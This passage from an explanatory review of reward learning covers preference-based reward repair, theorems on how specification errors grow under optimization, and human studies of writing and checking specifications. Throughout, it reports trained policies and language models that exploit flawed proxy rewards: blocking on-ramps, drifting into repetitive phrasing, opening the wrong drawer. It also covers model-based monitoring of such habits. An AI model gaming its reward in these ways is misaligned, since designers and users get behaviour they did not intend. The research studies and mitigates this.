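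Two tests are closer to refining a reward function from few labels. With 500 comparisons instead of 5,000, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, but the residual method stayed at 85% or above with either the heuristic or the language model's reward. In the other test, five volunteers answered 400 comparisons about opening a window, and the residual method again learned faster than PEBBLE. To help break ties, the volunteers' screen displayed each segment's true return, information a designer would not normally have.

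A prior also helps when some of the labels are wrong. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the button-pressing robot succeeded 99% of the time with the heuristic and 16% without a prior. With 15% wrong, the rates were 46% and 2%.

The quality of the prior still matters. For a two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote a reward that adds a speed term to terms for posture and height, so a walker that stands still at the right height already gets half the maximum reward. The residual must first cancel this incentive to stand still, and learning was slower than with a simple heuristic that rewards staying upright.

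### Penalties that favour lowering bad runs

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, also learns g with a neural network, but it is based on the view that a proxy's harmful errors are mostly rewards that are too high. The reason is that an agent exploits a proxy by finding behaviour that the proxy overvalues. The natural repair is therefore to lower those rewards.

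The loss first sorts the labelled pairs by whether the original proxy ranked them as the person did. D⁺ contains the pairs that it ranked correctly and D⁻ contains the rest. The learner then minimizes the sum of three terms:

1. The preference loss, which adds −log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(other)) over all pairs, where r̂ = r_proxy + g. It falls as the corrected reward assigns higher probability to the person's answers.
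2. λ₁ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over D⁺. This keeps the correction near zero on both trajectories when the proxy already ranked them correctly.
3. λ₂ times the average of g(preferred)² over D⁻. This keeps the correction near zero on the better trajectory of a misranked pair, so the learner has to lower the worse one.

Both weights equal 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺, so they shrink as that set grows. If the proxy's errors are of some other kind, the labels can then eventually outweigh the weighted terms.

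To illustrate the effect with the robot's two routes, suppose that the proxy ranked ten other pairs correctly, which makes both weights 1, and that g is zero on those pairs. The table gives the loss from the one misranked pair.

| Correction | g(dry) | g(wet) | Preference loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 2.13 | 0 | 2.13 |
| raise the dry route | +4 | 0 | 0.13 | 16 | 16.13 |
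| change both | +2 | −2 | 0.13 | 4 | 4.13 |
| lower the wet route | 0 | −4 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |

The last three corrections all put the dry route ahead by 2, so they have the same preference loss. The penalty separates them, and it makes raising the dry route by 4 worse than making no correction.

The loss has no term that stops g(wet) from falling further. At −10, the preference loss is still 0.0003, so more training keeps lowering g(wet). Repeated comparisons with some disagreement would determine the size of the gap.

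A correctly ranked pair can also limit a correct repair. Suppose the person prefers the shortcut to never reaching the goal, the proxy agrees, and this is one of the ten pairs in D⁺. The second term now penalizes any change to the shortcut's return, although the proxy overvalues it. The minimum moves to about −2.1 for the wet route and +0.2 for the dry one, so the predicted probability that the dry route is preferred is only 58%. The penalty treats a correct ranking as evidence that both returns are right, but one of them can still be badly off.

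Both penalties apply to the total correction over a trajectory. Adding 5 to the reward at one step and subtracting 5 at another step of the same trajectory therefore incurs no penalty, so the penalties do not determine which steps are corrected. Overlap between the compared trajectories narrows the options, because lowering the reward for a step they share does not change the difference between their total rewards. Beyond that, which steps are corrected depends on how the network extends the correction to similar transitions.

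### Which runs to compare

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward, then samples k trajectories from it and k from a fixed reference policy. It collects a preference between each trajectory from the trained policy and each one from the reference policy. The reference policy can be a crude heuristic or a policy trained to imitate a few demonstrations. Comparing against it makes bad behaviour by the trained policy show up in the labels.

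Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example where this works very well. In a version adapted to the robot, there are 100 routes. The proxy ranks route 1 first and route 100 second, but route 100 is actually best and route 2 second best. The reference policy always takes route 2. The first comparison is between routes 1 and 2, the person prefers route 2, and the learner lowers route 1's reward. Route 100 now has the highest reward, so one preference is enough. With random pairs, it would take 50 comparisons on average to reach one that includes route 1.

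The method can fail. In one example, the robot's route after the first repair is better than the reference but not the best. The proxy already ranks this route above the reference, so the loss discourages further change. The robot therefore never tries the best route, which the proxy undervalues.

### Four tasks with flawed proxies

The main experiments used four simulated tasks on which earlier research had shown that optimizing the proxy leads to bad behaviour.

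| Task | What the policy does when trained on the proxy | Reference policy | Preferences per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic regulation | keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low | imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | saves money at the expense of the patient's health | imitates a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
| Highway traffic | blocks the on-ramp to keep average speed high | imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
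| Watering tomatoes in a grid | stands at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | waters a few of the tomatoes | 361 |

These budgets are small for learning a reward function but large for a person to label. However, the 361 preferences come from only 38 trajectories, 19 from each policy, so ranking those 38 from best to worst would answer every question. For the same reason, the 361 answers carry less information than 361 comparisons of separate runs would.

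A program, rather than people, generated every label by sampling from the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues justify this by the cost of collecting so many preferences from experts. The learner assumes the same model, so the labels contain random mistakes but no systematic ones. In the tomato task, slightly noisier labels made no difference, but performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise parameter. Doubling it would, for example, reduce the program's chance of labeling a pair correctly from 90% to 75%.

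The baselines included learning a reward from scratch, penalizing departures from the reference policy, and the residual method of Cao and colleagues. The first results used three random seeds. After two rounds, PBRR had a clearly higher true return than every baseline in three of the tasks, and it matched learning from scratch in the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline in every task.

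The researchers then added six seeds, mostly with fewer rounds. In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round, and no baseline was significantly better than PBRR after the first round of preferences. Requiring a significant difference in only one of several rounds is a lenient test, but chance is unlikely to explain the consistent direction of the results.

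In the tomato task, learning from scratch failed because of the ambiguity about steps. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The labels favoured runs that visited more tomatoes, and after 1,800 preferences the learner rewarded every visit, so the agent stayed at one tomato.

The residual method failed in that task for a different reason. It compared the agent's runs only with each other. In every run the agent headed for the sprinkler, and in the better ones it watered a few tomatoes on the way. The learner kept raising the reward along that path, so the agent never explored the rest of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the priors used by Cao and colleagues worked because they led the robot towards the real goal.

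Their version of the residual method also differs from the original in that it compares long trajectories instead of 50-step segments and uses a different training algorithm. It keeps the cap of 1 per step, which alone could have limited the method wherever the proxy's errors were larger than that.

An ablation replaced PBRR's loss with the ordinary preference loss but kept its way of choosing pairs. Performance became less stable and the true return fell in all four tasks. In early rounds, the person nearly always prefers the reference run, so the ordinary loss raises the reward of whatever the reference policy did. In the tomato task, the agent then went only to the three tomatoes that the reference policy waters. Adding PBRR's penalties to the residual method did not raise its performance to PBRR's, except in traffic, so the penalties and the choice of pairs both contribute.

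Removing either penalty alone had no harmful effect in the traffic and tomato tasks. The penalty on correctly ranked pairs mattered more in pandemic regulation, while the penalty on preferred trajectories mattered more in insulin dosing. Either penalty seems to be enough in some environments, but the results don't show how to predict which one a given environment requires.

In further tests, PBRR still beat the other methods for repairing a proxy when the proxy undervalued good behaviour, although it then needed more preferences in the tomato task. A randomly initialized reference policy worked about as well as the designed ones, which suggests that the contrast it provides matters more than its quality. PBRR adds a correction to the proxy, which is useful only if the proxy is already partly right. With a random neural network as the proxy, PBRR did not come close to the best performance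 in the tomato task.

A designer could not repeat the whole procedure without the true reward, because the researchers chose the learning rate, network size and length of reward training using preferences that involved runs of a policy trained on that reward. They tuned the methods that learn from scratch in the same way, so the comparison remains fair, but performance with untuned settings could be lower. All the results measure the true return of the trained policy, so they do not test whether g is correct on transitions that this policy avoids.

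### What the theorems cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee, and the experiments satisfy the assumptions of neither in full.

The first result bounds cumulative regret, the total over T rounds of how far the compared policies fall short of the best one. In the simplest version, where the dynamics are known, this total grows roughly like √T, so 100 times as many rounds cut the average shortfall per round by a factor of about ten. The theorem assumes that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model.

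It also needs an exploration rule. In each round, the algorithm works out which policies could still be optimal and which two of them have the most uncertain difference. It compares the trained policy with the reference only if that pair is nearly as informative, to within a factor C₁, and otherwise compares the most uncertain pair. At C₁ = 1 it always compares the most uncertain pair, as does the earlier method that supplied the proof. The experiments set C₁ to 0, which switches the rule off, because finding the policies that could still be optimal is infeasible in large environments.

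The bound matches that of the earlier method up to constants. It has no term that shrinks when the proxy is better, so it does not explain why starting from a proxy should reduce the number of preferences needed. The constants are also large. One of them, κ, grows exponentially with the largest possible return. It is about 405 in the researchers' test on random environments with six states and four-step episodes, and would be nearly 500 million if returns could reach 20. In that test, regret did grow more slowly than √T, but the researchers had to use a narrower confidence width than the theorem specifies, because at full width the algorithm would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

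The other theorem applies with the exploration rule switched off. It states that if retraining on the repaired reward returns the same policy as in the previous round, that policy is at least as good as the reference. The argument has three steps:

1. The policy has not changed, so the person has already compared its runs with those of the reference.
2. The policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so under that reward none of its runs has more regret than any reference run.
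3. The repaired reward agrees with every label, so the same ordering holds under the true reward.

A run's regret here is the sum of how much worse each action was than the best one available at that moment. A robot that takes a slippery shortcut and happens to stay dry has a high return but high regret. The theorem assumes that people label by this regret without mistakes, that they compare every possible run of one policy with every possible run of the other, and that training finds an optimal policy. The simulated labels, however, were noisy, depended on returns and covered only a sample of runs.

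The theorem guarantees little even when its assumptions hold. It does not guarantee that the policy ever stops changing, and a policy can match the reference policy while performing far worse than the best one, as in the failure case with the undervalued route. With a random reference policy, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, although this choice worked well in the experiments.

### Training longer on the repaired reward

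Further training on a correct reward would not make the policy worse unless the training algorithm failed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their repaired rewards by training new policies on them, with new random seeds and for more steps than were used during repair. The new policies again came close to the best performance in traffic, pandemic regulation and insulin dosing. With longer training, performance held up in traffic, improved in pandemic regulation and eventually deteriorated in insulin dosing.

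An under-determined correction would produce this kind of deterioration. During repair, each round's policy in these three tasks started from the reference policy's weights and trained for a limited number of steps, so the labels covered the behaviour that such a policy reaches. Further optimization can lead to behaviour that no one compared, where only the network's extrapolation determines g. The experiment does not establish that this caused the deterioration.

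Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during repair, which makes the step count part of the specification. A designer who later switches to a faster training algorithm could train past the safe point without noticing, because the repaired reward can keep rising while the patient's health gets worse.

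## Theorems and experiments on optimizing an under-constrained specification

The repaired reward for insulin dosing trained good policies at first but worse ones with longer training. More generally, a specification can match the person's judgments on nearly every trace that existing agents produce and still train a bad policy, because training searches for traces that the specification accepts, including those it accepts wrongly.

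If a specification wrongly accepts a shortcut through a puddle, a robot optimizing that specification will take the shortcut even when its advantage is slight. For example, if the robot reaches the goal on 90% of attempts by the dry route and 99% by the shortcut, and the specification gives a reward of 1 for arriving by either route, the policy that maximizes expected reward always takes the shortcut.

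### How far the error rate can rise

Let P be the distribution that the labelled traces came from and Q the distribution of traces under the new policy. Let B be the set of traces that the specification and the person label differently. Then

Q(B) = Σ Q(τ) = Σ P(τ) · Q(τ)/P(τ) ≤ W · P(B),

where the sums run over the traces τ in B, and W is the largest value of Q(τ)/P(τ) over all traces. In words, the error under the new policy is at most the error under the labelled distribution times the largest ratio between the two distributions. If the new policy can produce a trace that had no chance of appearing before, W is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same rewriting, called importance weighting, to analyse learned rewards.

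Suppose the shortcut makes up 0.5% of the robot's old behaviour and the specification labels everything else correctly, so the specification's error is 0.5%. Ten random traces all miss the shortcut with probability 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, and it takes 598 traces to include it with 95% probability. If a policy learns to take the shortcut every time, the specification's error on that policy's behaviour is 100%. The ratio is 1/0.005 = 200, and 200 × 0.5% = 100%, so the bound is exact here.

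A 200-fold shift also greatly increases the number of traces needed. For formulas of at most six nodes, the Occam bound requires 126 random traces for an error of at most 0.1. To guarantee the same error after the shift, the error on the old distribution must be at most 0.0005, which takes about 25,000 traces.

Ratios this large are easy to reach. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities cancel in the ratio Q/P. If the old policy took each of a trajectory's actions half the time and the new policy always takes them, the ratio doubles at every step. It passes 1,000 after ten steps and a million after 20. A large ratio is harmless if the specification is right about the traces that became common, so W measures exposure to mistakes in the specification but cannot predict them.

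### When a small error guarantees low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem for rewards. It uses "error-regret mismatch" to describe a learned reward that is accurate on the data but whose optimal policy has high regret. Lukas Fluri gives the formal statements in a post on the forum LessWrong.

The data come from a distribution D over state-action pairs. The error of a learned reward R̂ is the average of |R̂ − R| under D, divided by the range of the true reward R. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. D is safe for ε and L if every R̂ with error at most ε leads only to policies with regret below L.

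The encouraging theorem is that D is safe for some small enough ε if it gives every state–action pair a positive probability. The ratio bound gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version. Let d be the probability of the rarest pair.

1. No policy can visit a pair more than 100% of the time, so the ratio is at most 1/d, and the error under any policy is at most ε/d.
2. With discount factor γ, R̂ therefore misjudges the return of any policy by at most ε · range(R) / ((1 − γ)d).
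3. A bad policy can look as good as the best one only if the two misjudgements together cover the gap between them, so the regret is at most 2ε · range(R) / ((1 − γ)d · range(J)), where range(J) is the gap between the best and worst true returns.

Fluri and colleagues replace the 2 with √2 and show that the result is tight up to a further factor of √2. With a million state–action pairs, d, the probability of the rarest pair, is at most one in a million. To keep regret below 0.1, the guarantee then requires an average error below about 7 × 10⁻⁸, which nobody could check with a handful of labels.

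The discouraging result fixes ε in advance. If some policy has regret of at least L, and the pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under D, then D is unsafe. A learned reward function could match the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, where it gives the maximum reward. Its average error would stay below ε because D rarely samples those pairs. The bad policy would earn the maximum at every step, so no other policy could beat it. For example, if the steps of the shortcut make up 0.5% of the labelled steps, a reward function with an average error of 1% can make the shortcut optimal.

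Collecting the data differently may not help. Suppose there are 100 bad policies and no two of them ever visit the same pair. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so for any D, at least one has a share of 1% or less. With ε = 1%, every data distribution is therefore unsafe. More generally, 1/ε such policies are enough to make every data distribution unsafe.

Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that, for these methods, a small enough error guarantees a policy better than the reference if D covers every pair and the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. But for any fixed error and penalty weight, D is unsafe if it gives a low enough probability to the pairs that some worst-possible policy visits. They prove a similar negative result for the standard way of training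 chatbots, which penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference. It applies when every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give.

The KL penalty is not enough because it grows slowly as answers get rarer. The penalty for always giving an answer that the reference gives with probability p is ln(1/p) times the penalty weight. This is 5.3 times the weight for p = 0.5% and only 13.8 times for one in a million. But overvaluing an answer adds to the measured error in proportion to p. So as an answer gets rarer, the mistake in the reward function has to be only slightly larger to make the answer worth choosing, and it becomes much harder to notice in the data.

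These worst-case theorems establish that a harmful R̂ exists, but Fluri does not establish how often a real learner would find it. A small hypothesis class could exclude it, since most six-node formulas cannot wrongly accept one rare route and classify every other route correctly. But some can, such as F g ∧ ¬w, whose only mistake among the three-step traces is accepting the wet crossing.

### True performance as optimization continues

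Most recent experiments on over-optimization train language models. The policy is the language model, an episode is usually one answer to a prompt, and the reward comes from a model trained on comparisons between answers. Having people judge every stage of training would be expensive, so the experiments use a larger model or an outside benchmark instead.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained small reward models on comparisons for 1,000 prompts, using a much larger reward model in place of a human judge. They then trained a policy on each small model for 6,000 steps, usually with eight random seeds. In the first round, the larger model's score for the policy fell below zero after the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200 nats. KL divergence is the average of ln(Q/P) over the new policy's own answers, so at 200 nats a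 typical answer was roughly e²⁰⁰ times as likely as before, which is too large a ratio for the ratio bound to be useful.

Three studies report declines in other tasks. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story writers on the verdicts of judge models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model to counsel patients and another to write stories. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning.

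| Study and task | Measure of true performance | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raychev and colleagues, stories | Elo rating from a larger judge | 803 (peak) | 501 (step 460) |
| Baldo and colleagues, counselling | outside benchmark | 3.69 (peak) | 3.37 (step 200) |
| Baldo and colleagues, stories | outside benchmark | 58.9 (peak) | 54.8 (step 200) |
| *Better Call Reward*, legal reasoning | accuracy on 84 held-out examples | 0.500 (step 15) | 0.333 (step 45) |

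In the last three rows, the learned reward rose while true performance fell. The legal result is based on a drop from 42 correct answers to 28, but a larger test at the end of training supports it. Of 320 held-out examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original model had got right, and it corrected only 4 of the original model's mistakes.

Accuracy on a fixed set of labels poorly predicted how well a judge would train a policy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on labelled pairs of stories at every model size, but policies trained by the direct judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The larger judge that rated the policies also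 answered directly, so it might have favoured policies trained by similar judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that enough optimization could exploit even the large reward model they had planned to treat as the true reward for a chatbot. Evaluations that use a reward model in place of human judgement may therefore miss some of the damage from optimization.

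A peak followed by a decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every value is wrong, but optimization does no harm because the ranking is still correct. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimization selects.

### Whether the exploited behaviour was rare or mis-scored

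Either factor in the bound can cause the failure. The exploited behaviour may have been so rare that almost no labels covered it, or it may have been common but the reward scored it wrongly.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the first pattern in simulated tasks that included the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato problems from the reward-repair experiments. Each task had a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and the proxy reward correlated with the true reward on that policy's behaviour. Policies trained on the proxy usually ended up in situations that the base policy almost never produced, such as a car stopping on an on-ramp and staying there, and the correlation broke down in those situations.

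In the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of the story experiment, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A person labelling a few of these replies or stories separately would have no reason to object, because each is harmless on its own. The problem is the repetition, which a label on a single trace cannot capture.

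In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide a clear example of the second pattern. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, and a general-purpose reward model, Robometer, scored each attempt from eight camera frames. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper drawer in 14.1%. Across five training runs, successes rose by an average of 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the drawer instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which was within the margin of error.

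Wrong-drawer failures became less than twice as common, so the ratio was far below 200. Ten random attempts by the untrained arm would have had a 78% chance of including at least one such failure. The problem was Robometer's score, which averaged 0.61 for these failures, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. On a physical arm, the policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's record.

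Two common checks did not reveal the fault. Task success rose during training, and Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little and were easy to recognize. When successes were compared with wrong-drawer failures, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training. A person or simulator labels the initial policy's attempts by type of outcome, and the designer compares the average reward of each type of failure with that of the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It needed between 120 and 512 attempts, and it can only assess types of failure that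 already occur in those attempts.

### Labels from the new policy

When the robot always takes the shortcut, one label on its new behaviour is enough to expose the fault that ten old labels probably missed. This remedy depends on the person recognizing the fault, and it requires new labels each time the policy changes.

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training, collecting comparisons for another 1,000 prompts from each new policy. The best procedure kept all earlier labels and restarted the policy from its original state in each round. This prevented the collapse seen in the first round, but the gains shrank after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Continuing from the previous round's policy was much worse when the reward model trained on a sample of the accumulated labels. The policy's outputs had become less varied, and its average true score stayed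 at or below zero in the last two rounds. A designer therefore has to retrain the policy from its original state each round as well as collect new labels.

More rounds may also be necessary because each one can remove one exploit and leave another. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the exploits they had discovered, but the policy still exploited the new version. New labels can also miss what matters, as they did for the residual method in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tomato task, where the agent kept heading for the sprinkler.

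A language model can do some of the monitoring. In Baldo and colleagues' main method, one model inspected 32 answers every five training steps and described suspicious habits that the reward model seemed to favour. A second model checked every answer for these habits and deducted 0.5 for each one. The counselling score ended at 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the story score at 60.5 instead of 54.8, though both still ended slightly below their peaks. The method assumes that the inspecting model can tell bad habits from good ones, a judgement the designer originally wanted from people.

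Ackermann and colleagues avoid collecting new labels by reweighting the existing comparisons. They periodically retrain the reward model, weighting each comparison by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the original policy, so that comparisons resembling current behaviour count for more. The method outperformed standard training on a summarization task and a chatbot task.

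The method has little to offer when labels are few. If ten labelled traces contain no shortcut, there is nothing to reweight. The error bound of Ackermann and colleagues also grows with the largest weight W. One of its terms is

W · C · √( (2/N) ln(2/δ) ),

where C limits the loss on one comparison and N is the number of comparisons. To offset a weight of 200 in this term, N has to grow by a factor of 40,000. For comparisons, the weight is the product of the ratios for both answers, so it can be larger still.

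### Pessimism where data are missing

A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about behaviour that its data leave undetermined. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that penalize regions where the reward estimate is less reliable, so that the policy gains less by exploiting its errors. One version trains several reward models and uses the lowest of their scores. Wolf and colleagues took the lowest score across the reward models from successive rounds. This worked better with models of 160 million parameters than with models of 70 million, and at the larger size it nearly matched the procedure that pooled all the labels.

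Taking the lowest score helps only if the models disagree about the exploited behaviour. Models with the same training data and design may share a mistake. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour answers containing apologies. The policy then kept producing such answers until training collapsed. If every model in the group had learned the same preference, the lowest score for these answers would also have been high.

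Pessimism can be made exact for formulas by accepting a trace only if every formula that fits the labels accepts it. If the labels are correct and the hypothesis class contains the intended formula, that formula fits the labels, so every trace the pessimistic learner accepts is acceptable to the person. This holds however far a policy moves from the labelled behaviour, so the ratio W no longer matters.

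However, the learner rejects many traces. With the robot's three original labels and five candidate formulas, only traces that satisfy F g ∧ G¬w pass all five. The robot must then stay off wet floor even after reaching the goal, which its owner may not care about. The learner rejects even more traces when the class of formulas is larger. The formula ¬g ∧ ¬w also fits the three labels, so a learner that considers all formulas of five nodes rejects every run that starts at the goal. With no limit on the formulas, for any unlabelled trace there is a formula that fits the labels but rejects that trace, so the agent may only repeat the runs that the person has already approved.

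A class that is too small loses the guarantee instead. If the learner considers only ¬w and G¬w, a robot that stands still on dry floor satisfies both. The class must be large enough to include the intended formula and small enough to leave the agent something to do, and neither condition is easy to verify from a few labels.

### Limits on departure from known behaviour

The remaining remedy limits the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on an average ratio instead of the largest one. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards on the base policy's behaviour, and let σ and σ′ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards there. For a new policy,

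(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ′ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

Here χ² is the average of the ratio minus one, over the states and actions the new policy visits. The theorem requires r to be positive and the base policy to have some chance of visiting everything the new policy visits.

We can apply the theorem to the robot by treating each run as a single choice. Suppose that under the old behaviour 39.5% of runs reach the goal on dry floor, 0.5% take the shortcut and 60% fail. The specification accepts 40% of runs and the person accepts 39.5%, which gives r = 0.99. For a policy that always takes the shortcut, χ² is 199. The theorem guarantees that the true success rate falls by at most 39.7 percentage points, and it actually falls by 39.5. For a policy that never fails but keeps the old ratio of dry-floor successes to shortcuts, χ² is 1.5. The theorem guarantees a true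 success rate of at least 91%, and the actual rate is 98.75%.

A weak KL penalty can lead to the second policy. Luo and colleagues use the fact that the best policy under a penalty of weight β multiplies the old probability of each run by a factor proportional to e^(r(τ)/β), where r(τ) is the run's reward. If every accepted run earns 1, the probabilities of dry runs and shortcuts change by the same factor, so shortcuts remain 1.25% of the runs that reach the goal. If the reward also includes a deduction for each step, the shortcut earns more because it is shorter. With the earlier returns of 5 for the dry route and 7 for the shortcut, shortcuts make up about 9% of the runs that reach the goal at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.25. A designer who adds a deduction for each step to speed up training may therefore need a much stronger KL penalty.

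The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues suggests a penalty weight proportional to √(1 − r²), but a weight estimated from a handful of labels can be badly wrong. If none of ten labeled traces contains the shortcut, the specification and the person agree on all ten, so the designer would estimate r = 1 and apply no penalty.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to the agent's actions or to the situations it reaches. Small changes in action can add up. In the insulin task, slightly lower doses at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee a minimum true reward in general. The table gives median true rewards over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Both limits use χ².

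| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | Limit on actions | Limit on states and actions visited | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Limiting the states and actions visited beat the base policy in every task. In pandemic regulation, however, the limit kept the policy close to a mediocre base, so it recovered little of the possible improvement. Computing this limit requires an additional network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The figures are for the best penalty weight that the researchers tried, and a designer without access to the true reward would have to guess the weight.

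Limits of this kind do not correct a fault that is already common. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so stopping earlier only reduced the damage. Luo and colleagues removed most of the increase by changing the reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place, rendered the images again and used Robometer to score them. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by 1.9 points instead of 10.9, and successes rose by 14.1 points. The correction requires a simulator that can move the objects back and a designer who already knows which mistake to look for.

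## Studies of people who supply and check the examples

Most experiments on refinement replace the person with a program that has the right answer. People can misread a formula, overlook a fault or be unsure what they want. Studies of people writing reward functions, reading specifications and judging traces give some idea of how often this happens.

### Reward functions written by hand

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people do this for an hour each. Most were graduate students, and all had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research.

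The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it ate at the previous step, it cannot eat while thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. The aim is for the agent to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise matches the task exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one participant added other rewards or penalties.

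Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that specified the wrong task, because its optimal policy did worse than it should for at least one placement of the food and water. Five of these functions failed even when the food and water were in adjacent corners, which is an easier placement. The other 11 failed only in harder placements, such as opposite corners. The software chose a new placement at random for each agent a participant trained. If all placements are equally likely, a participant who tested a function on one agent had a two-in-three chance of not seeing opposite corners.

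Participants made these errors mainly because they scored each situation by how good it seemed and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking. Another warned aloud against giving that situation a positive reward, for this reason, but submitted a function that gave it 0.5.

Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their reward functions to a learning algorithm and its settings, rather than to labelled examples. The figure covers the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier placements. The researchers trained three standard algorithms on every function these participants had tried. For 15 of them, an earlier function clearly outperformed the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant's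 discarded function produced about 28 steps without hunger per episode, compared with 0.2 for the submitted one.

The 68% may overstate the problem. An advantage of four steps in a 200-step episode was enough to count, and the researchers did not check whether the submitted function worked better with the participant's own algorithm. Some of the 15 may just have chosen badly. Their computer experiments give stronger evidence of overfitting. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent performed while learning from them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07).

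These participants wrote their reward functions by hand. Designers can now ask a language model to draft or criticize one, so the error rates may not apply today.

### Checking a specification by reading it

A learner could instead write the specification and ask a person to check it. Neider and Gavran preferred small formulas partly because people would understand them, and many researchers make similar claims for temporal logic. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

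A study tested 62 adults on specifications written in signal temporal logic for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for a robot's movements, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Participants were right 45% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. Translating the formulas into indented English or decision trees made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols were not the only obstacle.

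Participants tended to approve specifications. When a specification allowed the robot to lose, they gave more wrong answers than right ones. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether an interactive tool helps people check specifications. They gave 55 adults ten specifications each and asked whether the robot would always win. One group only read the specifications. The others had to steer the robot and record runs that satisfied each specification. They needed three winning runs to approve it or one losing run to reject it. For one group of those who steered, a program checked each run and refused any that violated the specification.

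| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the specification | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Recorded runs, with no check | 66% | 36 minutes |
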